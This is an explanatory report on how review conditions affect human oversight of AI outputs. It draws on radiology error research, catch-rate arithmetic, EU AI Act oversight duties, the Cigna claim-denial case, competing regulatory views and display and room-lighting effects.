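# How Review Conditions Limit Human Oversight of AI Outputs

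## What it means to review an AI output, and how review errors are counted

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In one common form, a person must approve each output, such as a diagnosis, a letter or a piece of software, before it takes effect.

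The value of a reviewer's approval depends on the person and the AI system, but also on the screen, the room, the time available for each case, the number of cases already reviewed that day, and the hours since the reviewer last slept. Gaube and colleagues observe that people who propose human oversight as a safeguard usually don't specify what it should involve. This raises the questions of which of these conditions change what reviewers catch, by how much, and whether rules should specify them.

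A *reviewer* is a person who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), reviewers are typically experts in the subject or people trained to spot AI failures. *Sign-off* is the recorded act of approving the output and taking responsibility for it. The *review medium* is the screen, software and form in which the reviewer receives the output and its evidence. *Review conditions* are the medium plus the reviewer's surroundings, time, workload and state of rest.

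### Three review jobs

A radiologist looking for bleeding in a CT scan of the head may use software that marks or highlights parts of the image that may show something abnormal. The FDA, the US medical-device regulator, calls this class of software computer-assisted detection. In a worked example from Gaube and colleagues, the tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. The radiologist sees the scan, the marks and the probability, and has to decide whether a marked region is a bleed. The radiologist must also decide whether the software has missed a bleed, which is harder and requires searching the scan much as if the software were absent. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool overrides it and changes the report.

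The radiologist signs the final report rather than the software's marks. The reporting standard of the American College of Radiology (ACR) requires the interpreting physician to produce and archive this report after every examination, and it doesn't allow nonphysicians to interpret the images. The physician is therefore also responsible for what the software failed to mark.

Clinicians who answer patients' messages with the help of AI drafts do a different sort of checking. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports on a five-week study of 162 clinicians at Stanford in 2023. The hospital's software sent each suitable message to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, together with the last clinic note and a few facts such as the patient's age and allergies. The clinician then saw the message and a draft reply, and could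 start from the draft or from a blank page. Because the draft was based on only part of the patient's record, a clinician who wanted to check it against the rest had to look that up separately. On average, clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. Over all replies, with or without a draft, they spent about two minutes reading and two and a half minutes writing.

A physician signs off on an AI-drafted reply by pressing "send". A sample draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* ends by telling the patient that a named person "reviewed and edited" the message. The draft included that line before the physician had touched it, though in this case the physician did review the draft and cut it from 103 words to 59. Some employers check more than whether the reply was sent. In the American Medical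 Association article *Never terse, always on*, a doctor at the health system Ochsner describes measuring the time from when a message is opened until staff send the reply.

The engineer reviews code from a coding agent, an AI program that writes software and submits it as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. As GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* explains, the engineer sees the old and new lines of each file, can tick a file as "Viewed", and finishes by choosing to comment, approve or request changes. The engineer can also run and test the code, which has no real counterpart in the other two jobs. If the agent is GitHub's own, Copilot, any required approval must come from someone other than the person who asked for the work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

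That other reviewer no longer has to be human. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to count Copilot's approval toward the required number of approvals, though the setting is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Machine review was already common before then. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that among agent-written pull requests that received any review, agents alone reviewed 57.6%, people and agents together reviewed 34.3%, and people alone reviewed 8.1%.

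An approval on GitHub records an account, a version of the code, a status and a time. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) points out that this record doesn't show what any person read, and that an agent working through someone's account leaves the same record as that person would. The radiologist's signature and the doctor's click similarly don't show what either of them checked. Ochsner's timer comes closer to measuring review, but a message can be open while the doctor is on the phone. Sign-off is therefore poor evidence of how well someone reviewed an output. Measuring that requires knowing which outputs were faulty and counting how many of them the reviewer caught.

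### How a reviewer misses a fault

Eye tracking provides a useful account of why people miss things. Starting in the 1970s, Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues recorded the gaze of clinicians searching chest x-rays for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes the three kinds of miss they identified. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never land on the nodule. In a recognition error, they land on it briefly and move on, with no sign that the clinician noticed it. In a decision error, the clinician looks at it for a long time, or keeps looking back at it, but does not report it.

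*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how missed nodules were sorted. A gaze within 2.8 degrees of the nodule counted as looking at it, and a threshold of 600 milliseconds separated recognition errors from decision errors. About 30% of misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so readers had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed.

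Looking at something is evidently not enough to notice it. In one experiment, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a chest CT scan and asked 24 radiologists to search the scan for nodules. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, although Wu and Wolfe report that those who missed it looked at it for a third of a second on average.

I would not lean hard on the exact shares.

According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single time cut-off will put some misses in the wrong class. The division of misses into three kinds has proved more reliable than their proportions, which vary with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors made up a fairly small share of misses in lung CT, and that search errors almost disappeared when readers moved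 through a three-dimensional model of the colon.

These categories of error also fit other jobs fairly well. An engineer may never open the file with the bug, may scroll past the faulty line without noticing it, or may notice the line and wrongly conclude that another part of the program handles the problem. These errors have different remedies. A display that brings the neglected file to the front might help the engineer who never opened it, but it does little for the one who read the line and dismissed it.

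Reviewers are also bad witnesses to their own searching. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe recount, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. This casts doubt on any rule that relies on reviewers to certify that they examined everything, and a "Viewed" tick is a certificate of that sort. Nor is complete coverage obviously the right goal, because experts learn what they can skip. In one CT study radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, yet that portion took in 75% of the nodules. (The other quarter of the nodules is a reason not to be too relaxed about skipping.)

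Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish errors that occur at random from errors that recur whenever the target is in a particular place in a particular scene. A reviewer who looks again has a fair chance of finding a target they missed at random, but is much less likely to find one they missed because of a recurring error.

Reviewers who have already seen a machine's answer also risk *automation bias*, the tendency to accept that answer when their own check would have shown it to be wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes how people rely too heavily on automated outputs and fail to detect the wrong or unfair ones. The bias can lead to any of the three kinds of miss. A radiologist may skip a region because the software left it unmarked, or may see a shadow there and dismiss it for the same reason. Experiments with radiologists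 and pathologists have measured the strength of this bias.

### Counting what gets through

The *catch rate*, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of faulty cases that a reviewer identifies as faulty. It is easy to confuse with the error rate over all cases. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything unread has an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of zero. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a day-to-day error rate of 3–5% for radiologists and an average of about 30% in retrospective studies. Much of this gap probably comes from which cases are counted, since most daily cases contain little to miss, whereas retrospective studies often start from patients who turned out to be ill.

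With the catch rate in hand, the number of faults that survive review is:

faults that pass = number of outputs × share faulty × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them (1%) are faulty. A reviewer who catches 90% of the faults misses 10, while one who catches 75% misses 25. The drop of 15 percentage points in the catch rate therefore multiplies the missed faults by 2.5. The same number would be missed if the reviewer still caught 90% but the system's fault rate rose from 1% to 2.5%.

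This crude formula counts a misspelt name and a missed tumour alike, and it relies on someone fixing every fault that a reviewer catches. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Most importantly, it leaves out *false alarms*, the sound cases that a reviewer marks as faulty. A reviewer who rejects all 10,000 outputs lets no fault through but is useless. Brady notes that, with more than 38 million screening mammograms in the United States in 2013, false positives cause patients a good deal of anxiety and harm.

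Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as signal detection, in which the reviewer gathers cues until the evidence of a problem seems strong enough to act on. A reviewer with a lower threshold for acting catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore plot the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, or *AUC*. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

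Reviewers with the same AUC can differ in how many faults they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Assume that suspicion follows a bell curve for sound cases and another of equal width, shifted upward, for faulty ones. A reviewer with an AUC of 0.92 could then catch 75% of faults with false alarms on about 9% of sound cases, or catch 90% with false alarms on about 24%. Among the 10,000 outputs above, the stricter setting stops 15 more faults and raises roughly 1,400 more false alarms, which take nearly 120 hours to clear up at five minutes each. That time may be well spent if the faults are brain haemorrhages, but it is surely wasted if they are typing errors. A change in review conditions can also raise the catch rate merely by making people more suspicious, so a study that reports only the catch rate can't show whether they got better at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

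### Why look to radiology

All these measures require someone to know which cases were faulty, and radiology has an unusual advantage here. Hospitals archive the images, so other readers can re-examine a case years later, whereas few other medical acts leave anything to review. Tissue from surgery or autopsy sometimes shows what a shadow on an image was. There are also many cases to study, since Brady estimates that about a billion radiologic examinations are done worldwide each year. Researchers have published on disagreement between readers since at least 1949, and they have also long studied the conditions in which radiologists work.

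The later diagnosis is an imperfect standard for counting errors. Brady cautions that tissue proof is not usually the basis for deciding that an error occurred, and that many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion. In one study, three experienced radiologists reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans. They disagreed in a major way with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. Hindsight also inflates the count. When reviewers reread old mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer, they found signs of cancer in 41% if they read blind and in 75% if they knew about the diagnosis. The best studies for this report fix the reference diagnosis in advance and change one condition at a time.

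There is also relatively little evidence on radiologists working with AI, given how much radiology AI exists. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* finds that most studies test the algorithm by itself.

The main limit of the radiology research, though, is that it concerns searching images. Wu and Wolfe think that lessons from flat films may be "only loosely applicable" even to newer kinds of scan, and a letter or a computer program differs from flat films even more. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, identifies omissions as especially hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. If a draft reply fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction, nothing on the page shows the error, and the doctor will find it only by knowing what ought to be there or by opening the patient's record. Eye-tracking results are of little use in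 such a case. Findings about tiredness and workload concern the reader more than the image, so they may apply better to other kinds of review.

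## What approval rules require now, and four views of what they should require

The European Union's AI Act probably contains the most detailed general rules on who must check an AI system and how. Article 14 binds the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, while Article 26 binds the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, bank or agency. Both articles cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk.

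### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to design the system, including its "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Oversight safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

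The provider must also enable the reviewer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, overrule it, and halt the system. The provider has to enable the reviewer "to remain aware" of automation bias too, but a warning in the manual might satisfy this duty, and nobody has to check whether reviewers who read the warning accept fewer wrong answers.

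Only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, requires a minimum number of reviewers. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training belong to the person, and authority is the power to overrule the system, so "support" is the word most likely to cover enough time or a decent screen, but the article doesn't define it. The article also preserves the deployer's freedom "to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the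 provider's oversight measures. A hospital could reasonably claim that this freedom includes giving each radiologist 150 scans a day.

Neither article sets a minimum time per output, a maximum number of outputs per hour, a maximum shift length or a type of screen. Neither requires anyone to measure the catch rate.

Such conditions could still become binding by another route. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, and the provider has to identify any oversight measures that it leaves to them. If the instructions for a haemorrhage detector required a diagnostic-grade monitor, or capped the number of scans per hour, a hospital would have to comply. The provider would be choosing the limit, however, and a company that sells its software on the promise of faster reading has little commercial reason to choose a strict one. (Fear of lawsuits may push the other way.)

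Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a log shows when a reviewer opened an output and when they approved it, an inspector could work out how long the review took, but the law sets no required review time to compare this with.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

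Even then, the duties will not cover many existing systems. A system already on the market or in use when the duties begin will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

The radiologist's haemorrhage detector probably falls under the 2028 date because it is a medical device. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a readable copy of the amending law, includes a new clause that lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for such products where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. This may reduce the software company's duty to design for oversight under Article 14, but the hospital's duty to assign competent people under Article 26 would remain.

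Software that drafts patient messages or writes code is less likely to count as high-risk, in which case neither article would cover the doctor or engineer who approves its work. But a company can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a reviewer, because human involvement doesn't affect how a system is classified under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

A milder training duty already applies. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since July 2026, the amended text has required them only to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee a specific level for any individual.

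Future guidelines may add detail. The Digital Omnibus directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that further guidance on providers' and deployers' duties will follow. The classification guidelines are not binding, and the later ones presumably won't be either.

A technical standard could matter more. The law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to an official harmonised standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. StandICT.eu's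 *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It therefore suits rules about screens and software better than rules about staffing.

### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Data protection regulators faced the same problem earlier. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. An organisation can avoid the restriction by adding a person to the process, so regulators have had to explain what kind of human involvement is enough. In its guidance on AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says a reviewer's involvement should be active rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and has to weigh other evidence too.

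The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, pays more attention to reviewers' working conditions in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it is not binding, but it covers most of what Articles 14 and 26 leave out. The EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers stable jobs, healthy hours and "appropriate and sufficient time for review". It also advises designers to avoid screens that overload reviewers or nudge them towards hasty approval, which even the choice of colours can do.

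The EDPS does not specify how much time is "sufficient". It points out that a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. It describes content moderators as a warning, since they often have seconds to assess a post that an automated system has flagged and may receive no counselling for what they see.

Its account of Robodebt shows why the power to overrule a system is not enough. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system to compare people's reported earnings with tax records, and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override them. But many processed them without proper review, because internal policies and performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

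### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a health insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum how Cigna, a large insurer, met this requirement. Its software, PXDX, compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. The software flagged mismatches, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors did not look at patient records.

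PXDX was a matching algorithm and did not resemble a modern AI model. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says the tool simply checks codes on common, low-cost procedures so that doctors are paid faster, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the check happens after treatment. That timing does make the reviews less urgent, but patients could still end up with the bill, and Cigna's reply doesn't explain what a doctor could contribute to a review in 1.2 seconds.

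Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Besides making doctors more careful, a rule that forced the slower pace would have required Cigna to use many more doctors or issue far fewer denials.

California has since barred health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or other software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or other competent professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law goes further than Article 26 because it names the evidence the reviewer must weigh, which would be hard to do properly in 1.2 seconds. But it sets no minimum review time and no limit on the number of cases, so a regulator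 who suspected rubber-stamping would have to prove what the reviewer did or did not consider.

The Cigna doctors would pass most tests of who should sign, because they were qualified and had the formal authority to give or withhold approval. There are four main views on what else, if anything, a rule should require.

### Require a competent person and leave the conditions to them

The simplest view is that the law should name a qualified, accountable person and let that person decide how to work. Much of medicine already works this way. For example, the American College of Radiology requires a physician's report but has set no minimum reading time per image.

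The best case for it comes from radiologists and vision scientists who oppose mandated limits on their field. They accept that heavier workloads, faster reading and longer shifts will almost certainly reduce accuracy at some point. But they object that nobody knows where that point is, and that it probably differs between readers, kinds of scan and hospitals. Some abnormalities are obvious in a fraction of a second, while others are missed even after minutes of looking, so a rule-maker has little basis for setting a limit.

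In a 2020 malpractice case, a radiologist was accused of missing a bleed on a CT examination of a man's head and neck. The radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on the examination. The plaintiff's lawyer obtained the keystroke records and argued that the reading was careless because it averaged half a second per image.

Seconds per image is a poor measure, though. Software can divide the same head scan into slices one millimetre or five millimetres thick, and a minimum time per image would make the radiologist spend five times as long on the thinner slices. Scans also come with several sets of images that radiologists often consult only if something looks odd. The opponents themselves estimate that an ordinary American workload leaves about a second per image, so most radiologists would fail to meet a strict minimum.

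Limits can also work against each other. Suppose a radiologist has 100 scans to read at five minutes each, which takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. A rule that slowed the pace to six and a half minutes per scan would stretch the day to 10 hours and 50 minutes. If another rule ended the shift at ten hours, some scans would wait until the next day unless the hospital could find another radiologist. A patient whose haemorrhage goes unread is worse off than one whose scan is read in a hurry, so the opponents think arbitrary limits could do more harm than no limits. They don't rule out later regulation, and they propose studies to measure how each radiologist's accuracy changes with speed.

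These arguments are persuasive against a single national number of seconds, but less so as a defence of present workloads. Those workloads depend heavily on staffing budgets and payment per scan, and they aren't based on careful research either. The objection that a limit without evidence is arbitrary therefore applies to current quotas too.

The view also assumes that professionals are free to use their judgement, but often they aren't. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some saw none. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations over the unfair ones, and participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiment concerned bias rather than missed faults,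 but it suggests that what an employer wants influences a reviewer's judgement. Employers also set the workload. A radiologist who thinks 80 scans a day is a safe maximum has very little control over that number if the hospital schedules 120, even with authority over each report.

### Specify minimum conditions

A second group would protect the reviewer from that pressure by writing some of the conditions into the rule. A *minimum condition* is a checkable requirement that the reviewer or employer must meet before a sign-off is valid. It might be a type of screen, a rest period or a *workload limit*, which caps the number of cases one person may review in a set period.

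Frank Lexa, chief medical officer of the ACR's Radiology Leadership Institute, has made a proposal of this kind for his own profession. Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits* reports that he would cap shifts at ten hours and set an hourly limit that depends on the type of case. The limits would be national, so no hospital could gain an advantage by ignoring them. He argues that overwork leads to errors, and that exhaustion and lost sleep harm radiologists' health and shorten their careers.

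Lexa's evidence includes the growth in demand. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of images a radiologist had to read per minute rose from 2.9 in 1999 to 16.1 in 2010. Another analysis found that on-call workloads grew by nearly 300% over 15 years. These figures show that the job has changed a great deal, but they alone don't show that accuracy has fallen, since many of the extra images are thinner slices of the same organ. Lexa also cites studies that link heavier caseloads to more errors, and the case for a particular hourly limit depends mostly on how good those studies are.

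Lexa and his opponents both want the limits to rest on scientific data, but they differ on what to do until the data are available. The Cigna case supports Lexa's side on this question. A regulator needs a lot of research to find the best reading time for a CT scan, but almost none to rule out 1.2 seconds per medical decision. A minimum can be well below what any careful reviewer would choose and still stop the worst practice.

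A written condition also shifts the burden of explanation from the reviewer to the employer. If a tired radiologist misses a bleed under a pure competence rule, the radiologist has to explain the mistake. With a ten-hour limit, a hospital that scheduled a fourteen-hour shift has to justify the schedule instead, and an inspector can find the breach in the rota before anyone is harmed. The EDPS makes a similar recommendation, that audits examine whether reviewers have enough time and information to intervene.

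The weakness of such conditions is that people can meet them without reviewing any better. A doctor can leave a claim open for five minutes while reading email. A limit set low enough to avoid criticism may also constrain almost nobody, and employers may start to treat it as the expected pace. New York's well-known 80-hour weekly limit for trainee doctors is another caution, because its author later admitted to having worked it out informally at home.

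Some review conditions are much easier to check than others. Rotas show how long people worked and purchase records show which monitor the hospital bought, but no document shows whether the room was quiet or the reviewer was paying attention. Rule-makers will be tempted to regulate the conditions that leave a record, even though other conditions may matter more.

### Require a measured catch rate

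If the aim is for reviewers to catch faults, a rule could require proof that they do. A hospital would have to show that its radiologists find a certain share of known errors when working with its software, on its screens and at its usual pace, but it could choose how to meet that standard.

This approach allows for the variation among reviewers that makes uniform limits hard to defend, because a fast and accurate reader can keep working quickly. It doesn't need revising whenever the software changes. It would have exposed Cigna's process at once, since a doctor who signs denials in batches without opening the records can catch a wrong one only by luck. It also makes organisations answer for the poor conditions they create. If tired reviewers fail the test, the employer has a reason to shorten their shifts.

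Measures that are easy to collect can't stand in for the catch rate. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask how independent their judgement was, and rightly stops there. Officers can only catch a wrong recommendation by departing from it, so

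catch rate ≤ share of outputs overridden ÷ share of outputs that are faulty

If VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases, officers who overrode 5% of its recommendations could have caught every error. If it was wrong in 20%, they caught at most a quarter. In either case, they may have overridden only sound recommendations and caught no errors. The agreement rate therefore can't show that a reviewer is good, though it can show that one is very bad if the system is known to be poor.

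The organisation therefore needs cases where it knows the right answer. Airport security creates them by projecting fictional weapons onto x-ray images of real bags, and the EDPS suggests similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions. With such *seeded faults*, known errors placed among real cases, the organisation could directly measure what reviewers catch. The paper also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust of overseers into institutions. Among other things, organisations would rotate overseers, have several people share decisions, and publish the results of empirical tests of how well the oversight works. Publication would matter because an employer who sets the test and keeps the score private has an interest in making the test easy.

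Neither the AI Act nor the EDPS sets a pass mark, and it's not obvious who could. A 90% catch rate might be excellent for subtle tumours but unacceptable for tenfold errors in drug doses. A pass mark would also need a limit on false alarms. The hardest faults to test for are probably the ones people worry about most, which are rare and of a kind nobody has thought to plant.

### Do not rest safety on individual approval

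The remaining view is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't do what the policies require of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because promising a human check makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to someone else when the algorithms go wrong.

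On this view, better screens and shorter shifts could even make things worse if they make a bad system look safe. Green would put the burden on the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead. If the agency had no evidence that its reviewers could catch the errors, it could not count on them as a safeguard.

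In the meantime, the reviewer is in the position Madeleine Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

In 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots over the Atlantic. They failed to recognise a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The EDPS notes that investigators found the pilots had not been trained to handle such a situation without automated help. "Pilot error" is an accurate but incomplete explanation, and it draws attention away from the training, procedures and cockpit design. The EDPS gives a similar account of a fatal crash involving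 an Uber test car. The safety driver had a television show playing on her phone, and US accident investigators blamed both her distraction and Uber's weak measures to keep drivers attentive.

Sign-off rules may make this easier, because a recorded approval shows the employer who approved the output. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that human oversight isn't a catch-all for managing AI risk. It also says that if a system causes harm, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. A reviewer who has 90 seconds per case would struggle to show that they followed instructions that assume ten minutes.

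Green's argument is strongest where the reviewer has little independent evidence. An official who sees a score for someone's risk of committing a crime can't yet check whether the prediction is correct. A radiologist can look at the scan, and an engineer can run the code. It would be a mistake to apply Green's pessimism directly to these jobs, although it may fit a doctor who gets a fluent draft and has no time to open the patient's record.

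Without individual approval, the patient also loses a named person who can explain the decision and change it before it takes effect. Other safeguards have gaps too. In very large operations, for instance, an organisation might check only a sample of outputs, but the EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. The view is most convincing as a claim about what to rely on, since a hospital can keep the signature and still plan on the assumption that the signer will miss many faults.

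### Where the views part

These positions overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. The same person could want a competent reviewer, a ten-hour limit on shifts, regular tests and a system that stays safe when the reviewer fails. But time and money are limited, and which of these measures should get priority depends on a few factual questions.

One question is whether review conditions change accuracy enough to matter. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 100 faults, if one extra minute per output raised the catch rate from 75% to 80%, reviewers would spend 167 more hours and catch five more faults, or about 33 hours per extra fault. If the catch rate rose to 90% instead, each extra fault would take about 11 hours. Either amount of time might be acceptable for catching brain haemorrhages, but would not be for spelling mistakes. If the true effect is close to zero, there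 is little reason for minimum conditions beyond protecting reviewers' welfare and preventing the most extreme abuses.

It also matters whether findings from radiology carry over to AI outputs. A limit that suits people searching scans might be far too loose for people checking long programs, or needlessly strict for people checking short letters. The less the findings carry over, the stronger the case for testing reviewers on their actual task.

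Written limits may also differ from what people do in practice. Employers may hire more reviewers, or they may ask their existing reviewers to misreport their hours. Jobs that have had legal limits for decades should give some idea of which is more common. If written limits routinely fail, Lexa's proposal loses much of its appeal even if he is right about fatigue.

Finally, it is unclear whether testing can replace rules about working conditions. A catch-rate requirement needs enough realistic faults to tell good reviewers from poor ones, and someone other than the employer to check the results. If organisations can manage that at a reasonable cost, a regulator has much less need to specify review times and monitors. Otherwise, the regulator has to choose between setting a rough limit on working conditions and accepting Green's conclusion that the approval should carry much less weight.

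## Does the screen or the room change what a reviewer finds?

The screen and the lighting are probably the easiest review conditions to write into a rule, because an inspector can check both with a hand-held meter. Radiology's professional bodies publish target values for both, and researchers have varied them in experiments and counted what readers missed. Bright room light can cause readers to miss a good deal on a dim, cheap screen. In a suitably dim room, an expensive screen seems to add very little, and readers may do worse in near-total darkness.

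### How room light hides dark detail

*Luminance* is the amount of light that a surface sends towards the eye, in candelas per square metre (cd/m²). A diagnostic screen in radiology typically shows black at about 1 cd/m² and white at about 350. *Illuminance* is the amount of light that falls on a surface, in lux. A typical office has nearly 500 lux. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidelines for Image Viewing and Reporting Systems* (2026), a British consultation draft from June, compares 25–75 lux to the lighting in a living room in the evening.

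A screen in a lit room never looks perfectly black, even when it is off, because its surface scatters some of the room's light back at the viewer. When the screen is on, this reflected light adds the same amount to every part of the picture. If Lmin and Lmax are the luminances of the screen's own black and white, and Lamb is the luminance of the reflected light, the contrast that reaches the eye is

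ratio = (Lmax + Lamb) / (Lmin + Lamb)

Lamb, the room light reflected by the screen, equals the illuminance multiplied by the screen's reflection coefficient. Pollard, Samei and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Ambient Lighting in Chest Radiology Reading Rooms*, used a medical screen with a coefficient of 0.007 cd/m² per lux. If a screen with that surface produces 1 cd/m² for black and 350 cd/m² for white, the ratio of white to black is 350 in complete darkness. At 50 lux the screen reflects 0.35 cd/m², and the ratio falls to 350.35 / 1.35, or about 260. At 500 lux it reflects 3.5 cd/m², and the ratio falls to about 79.

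The screen's contrast ratio depends on how much room light its surface reflects. With a reflection coefficient of 0.005, the ratio would be about 280 at 50 lux and 100 at 500 lux. RAD Magazine's *How resolution, calibration and the reading environment shape diagnostic accuracy* says medical displays typically reflect around 3% of room light even with an anti-reflective coating. If the screen scatters that light evenly in all directions, the coefficient is about 0.0095 and the ratio at 500 lux is about 61.

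The overall ratio also understates how much reflected light harms the dark parts of an image. In a dark room, two dark greys of 1.0 and 1.1 cd/m² differ by 10%. With 3.5 cd/m² of reflected light, they become 4.5 and 4.6 cd/m², a difference of about 2%. Two light greys of 300 and 330 cd/m² still differ by almost 10% under the same reflected light. This matters for chest x-rays because air looks dark on them. In a pneumothorax, air has leaked into the space around the lung, and the visible sign can be a faint line in a dark region. A bright room is much less likely to hide an error in a letter, because black text on a white page has more contrast than a reader needs.

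A technician can recover some of the contrast lost to reflected room light by lowering the screen's own black level. Pollard and colleagues did this in their experiment, so that black appeared at 1.10 cd/m² in both a dark room and a room at 50 lux. The method stops working once the reflected light alone exceeds the intended black. At 500 lux, black would appear at 3.5 cd/m² even if the screen emitted no light for it. Restoring a contrast ratio of 350 would then require a white of more than 1,200 cd/m², so turning down the lights is far easier.

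### Greyscale calibration and pixel pitch

People don't see equal steps in luminance as equal steps in brightness, and they are especially bad at telling very dark levels apart. *The Vision Science of Medical Monitor Characteristics* explains that medical screens therefore need calibration to a standard curve. This curve, from the common medical imaging standard DICOM, assigns a luminance to each grey value so that equal steps in the image data look about equally large to the viewer.

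To calibrate a screen, a technician measures its output at a series of grey levels and loads a table of corrections into the screen or the computer's graphics card. Later checks measure how far the screen's contrast has drifted from the curve. Calibration also makes different screens look alike, so a radiologist reading at home should see much the same picture as a colleague in the hospital.

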